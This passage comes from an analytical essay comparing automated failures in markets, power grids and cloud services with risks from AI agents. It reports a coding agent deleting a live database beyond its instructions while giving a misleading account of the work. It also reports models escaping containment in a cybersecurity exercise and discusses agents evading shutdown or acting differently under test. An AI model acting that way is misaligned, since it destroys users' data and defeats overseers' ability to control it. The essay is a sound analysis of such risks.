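In Bostrom's account of the crash, the faulty assumption was that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. Grossi's (2016) review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* quotes the passage at length, along with the remark that "The algorithm just does what it does".

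The trading records only partly support this example. Volume was a poor measure of the number of buyers that afternoon. But Bostrom also described the mutual fund company's program as driving the spiral by selling faster, and CME's figures cast doubt on that for the minutes when prices fell fastest. Knight's router is a clearer case of a program that kept running after its assumptions had failed.

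Bostrom also pointed out that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange's five-second pause needed no human decision. His conclusion about superintelligent machines depends on further premises that no market crash can support, including that people will build such a machine and be unable to switch it off.

Scharre developed his comparison in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. According to a review by AI and Faith, he chose high-frequency trading because adversaries there also compete at high speed in complex, uncontrolled environments. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told him that AI should ideally provide information and people should make the decisions. He acknowledged that this arrangement "breaks down" when events move faster than people can act, as they do in trading.

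Circuit breakers work in markets because an exchange can impose them on every trader. Rival armies have no such authority over them, and each might fear that the other would use a pause to attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, urges military leaders to learn from financial regulators' safeguards. But an army's limits on its own weapons would be more like a trading firm's pre-trade controls than a market-wide halt.

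There is no known case of a flash war, so Scharre's conclusion rests on the analogy. Hammond and colleagues describe an incident that supports part of that conclusion. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead. Human supervision did not prevent the mistake, but the mistake did not set off an exchange of fire.

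Hammond and colleagues' premise about speed depends on competition. A trading firm that reacts a thousandth of a second late may lose a trade to a rival, and armies may fear a similar disadvantage. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for a podcast, reported Scharre's view that competition could lead militaries to remove people from decisions even if they would rather keep them involved. A company that runs the only power grid in a region has no such rival, so it can choose a slower system.

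The evidence for instability among learning agents is also limited. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied it mainly in small, abstract games with simple AI systems. They suggest that regulators could require agents to pause or return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit how many agents interact and how often they learn from new data.

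### Perrow's "normal accidents"

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory of why some failures may be impossible to prevent. He classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, leaving little slack or time to intervene.

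Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Nasdaq's validation check, for example, blocked the Facebook auction it was meant to protect.

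Todd La Porte and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some complex, tightly coupled organisations very rarely have serious accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, whose safety they attributed to constant training, backup staff and a habit of reporting small errors.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too loosely to test, and that most disasters had more ordinary causes. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A similar fault had occurred at another American plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

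Knight's failure supports Hopkins's argument, since a second check of the eight servers would have prevented it. The crash of 6 May 2010 fits Perrow's theory better, because programs that apparently worked as designed caused harm together.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada lost power. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

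The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines. According to IT World Canada, its control room relied on a program that displayed and sounded an alarm when something went wrong on the network. The program stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had.

The Register (2004) called the alarm program's breakdown a silent failure. Two parts of the software changed the same data at the same moment, which sent the program into an endless loop. The supplier, GE Energy, said its customers had run the software for more than 3 million hours without triggering this timing fault.

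Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and each line shut off. Their current moved to other lines and overloaded them. People at neighbouring companies phoned about the disturbances, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not grasp how serious the situation was.

At 4:06 p.m. the overloaded Sammis-Star line shut off too. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, this closed a major route for power from eastern to northern Ohio and overloaded nearby lines. Within about seven minutes, the blackout had reached New York and Ontario.

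Events in those seven minutes moved too fast for people to manage, which supports the argument about speed. But FirstEnergy's operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. They had the means to cut demand during that time but did not know they needed to. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout.

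The alarm fault was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability organisation, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. This emphasis is reasonable, because the trees would have been untrimmed even if the alarm had worked, and FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm program had failed but did not tell the control room. Still, the fault explains why the operators stayed passive for so long.

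### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

AWS rents computers and data storage to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in northern Virginia that lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

A computer looks up DynamoDB's address in DNS, the internet's directory, before connecting to it. One AWS program, the Planner, keeps writing new plans for which machines should answer at each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans, so two can continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. The table shows how this went wrong, using invented plan numbers.

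| Step | What happened | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then runs into long delays | 9 |
| 2 | The Planner writes many newer plans, and Enactor B applies plan 50 | 50 |
| 3 | Enactor A finally applies plan 10, relying on its old check | 10 |
| 4 | Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old | None |

The deletion left the directory with no address for DynamoDB and stopped the Enactors from applying any later plan. Engineers found the source of the problem after 50 minutes but did not finish restoring the addresses until 2:25 a.m.

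The outage continued because the system that starts new virtual computers had meanwhile lost its connections to many physical servers. It had so many connections to restore that attempts timed out before they finished, and the system added more attempts to the queue. This was a positive feedback loop like those in market crashes, but it ran through a queue of work instead of prices. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m.

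Two safeguards also caused problems. An automatic health check took working equipment out of service because it was testing new machines whose network connections were not ready. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Earlier, AWS's customer support site had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty reply from one of its subsystems prevented customers from opening support requests for almost three hours.

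The outage closely fits Bostrom's premises. Checking a plan once was sensible as long as updates were quick, but Enactor A kept relying on that check when updates were slow. The outage also fits Perrow's theory, since AWS used several Enactors to make the system more reliable, and the fault could occur only with more than one.

The outage gives less support to the idea that everything happens too fast for people to intervene. Customers lost service immediately, but repairs and slow recovery took up most of the next 14 and a half hours. People made those repairs, partly by switching off automation.

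### An AI agent that deleted a live system

Neither the blackout nor the AWS outage involved an AI agent making decisions. The AI Incident Database contains a software developer's account of a smaller failure that did. The developer had given Anthropic's Claude, working as a coding agent, access to a live system on AWS.

The developer was using Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems and records what it has built in a file. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything again. The developer cancelled this and asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

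The agent reported that it had found the duplicates and was deleting them. This "sounded correct" to the developer, who meanwhile copied the missing file to the new computer. The agent then used that file to delete the live system as well, including its database. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, even when other information contradicts them. The developer could have compared the agent's list with an independent record of the live system, but had little reason to doubt a plausible report. Bainbridge's work on supervision suggests that people find it hard to keep up this kind of checking.

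This is one person's account of one mistake, so it is not evidence of how often agents do such things. But it suggests a simple safeguard: withholding permission to delete the live database would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent misunderstood. This restriction works like the hard blocks that stopped part of Citigroup's mistaken basket.

### How markets differ from other infrastructure

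| | Markets | Power grids | Cloud services | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people pause the system? | Usually, for minutes at a time | Only by cutting off customers | Partly, by limiting requests or turning off automation | On the ground, but not in flight |
| Can they reverse the damage? | Often, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel some trades | They can restore power but not undo injuries or spoiled goods | Often for data with backups, but not for lost business | Delays end, but deaths are permanent |
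| Is there a complete record? | Good for completed trades, weaker for cancelled orders and linked markets | Detailed, but spread among many companies | The provider holds it and decides what to publish | Good for airliners, uneven elsewhere |
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly traders and investors | Everyone who needs electricity | Mostly customers and their users | Passengers, crew and bystanders |
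| How fast must people respond? | Within seconds or minutes | Sometimes within an hour, sometimes within seconds | Within minutes or hours | Within seconds for a moving vehicle |

The power grid is the hardest system to pause, because power stations have to match demand at every moment. Operators can disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, but this is itself a small blackout, so they have a reason to hesitate.

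Transport systems can partly shut down. On 11 January 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for about an hour and a half after a system that sends safety notices to pilots failed. Aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations. Share trading can halt without such an exception because nothing physical is moving.

Infrastructure failures can also be harder to reverse than trading failures. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May 2010. In the 2003 blackout, some Americans waited up to four days for power, and Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

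Good records help people prevent a second failure. Economists could study the E-Mini crash account by account. After the blackout, investigators had to combine records from many companies, and some of the clocks did not agree. Outsiders who want to check AWS's explanation of its outage have much less to work with, because AWS holds most of the evidence.

The people who bear a loss are also not always those who could have prevented it. Knight's trading loss fell on Knight and its shareholders, which gave the firm a strong motive to fix its software. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that users of the messaging service Signal lost access for hours during the AWS outage. Most of them had no contract with AWS.

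Even direct customers may recover little. Suppose an online shop pays a cloud company $1,000 a month and earns $500 an hour in profit. If an outage takes the shop offline for 14 hours, it loses $7,000. Cloud companies normally compensate customers with credits against their bills, so even a credit for the whole month would cover only a seventh of the loss. Cloud companies therefore do not pay the full cost of their mistakes, although they still have reputations to protect.

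### Two readings of the record

The record supports a fairly optimistic reading, in which damage was usually contained and controls improved. For example, Knight survived its loss, and exchanges introduced price bands after the 2010 crash.

Failures outside finance have led to similar responses. After the blackout, the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of Ohio's grid, according to *Power Blackout*, FERC's list of its actions. In 2005, Congress passed a law to make voluntary reliability standards binding. AWS switched off its faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix it. It also promised to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers, which distribute traffic, could remove after failed health checks. Like a price band, this limit restricts the size of a mistake without requiring anyone to identify the cause.

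Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies trading agents and one of Hammond's co-authors, told the Future of Life Institute that regulators could learn lessons for much more advanced AI from regulating today's agents.

A more pessimistic reading of the same events is that controls came only after losses and often addressed only the latest one. Knight's repairs after its smaller loss in 2011 did nothing to protect its router. The Task Force found that tree contact, poor operator training and a poor view of the network had also contributed to earlier blackouts.

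AWS's history is less clear. *Post-Event Summaries* lists five failures in northern Virginia from November 2020 to October 2025, and *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of DynamoDB, a database service that failed again during that period. The list doesn't show whether AWS became less reliable, because its services also grew enormously and AWS chooses which failures to include. But it does show that repairs after one failure did not prevent others.

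The optimistic reading, that people learn from failures, suits markets better than other infrastructure because it depends on the first failure being tolerable. Suppose a system has one serious failure, and its owners then install a control that prevents any repeat. This is an expensive way to learn if the failure costs $10 million, but if it kills 90 people, the control protects others and does nothing for those who died.

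Markets also had outside help that may not exist elsewhere. The Federal Reserve lent to the Bank of New York overnight, and investors rescued Knight within days. Neighbouring power companies can send electricity to a grid in trouble, but the connections between grids also spread the 2003 blackout across state and national borders.

### Where the comparison fails

The trading programs in the best-documented cases followed narrow rules. Power Peg could send millions of orders, but it could not look for passwords, write new software or persuade Knight's staff to leave it running. Recent AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, and they can work in groups by exchanging messages and dividing tasks.

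*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that ordinary algorithms exploited temporary market imbalances in the 2010 crash, while AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to do so and might even destabilise a system deliberately. The crash is not a test of this prediction, because none of the programs blamed for it could plan in that way.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped containment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into another AI company's systems, according to Philosophy News' *OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Why A Kill Switch Is Not Enough*.

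Such behaviour weakens some of the safeguards that work in markets. Disconnecting Knight's router would have stopped its orders, because the faulty code ran only on Knight's own servers. An agent that has gained access to other computers might keep running after its owner shuts down the first one. Testing also becomes less reliable if an agent can act differently in a live system than it did in the test.

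AI agents could also avoid some older failures. A language-model agent can read an instruction in context and may notice that a result is absurd, which the program that sold 75,000 E-Minis could not do. An agent might also have noticed that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped while its neighbours were calling about disturbances. But the deletion of the developer's database is a reason not to depend on an agent's judgment.

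Trading orders are also easier to check than most other instructions. An order has a price and a quantity, so a simple program can reject one that is too large. A command to a cloud system may have no number that shows how much damage it could do. For example, deleting a test database and deleting the only copy of a company's records can take the same command with only the name changed.
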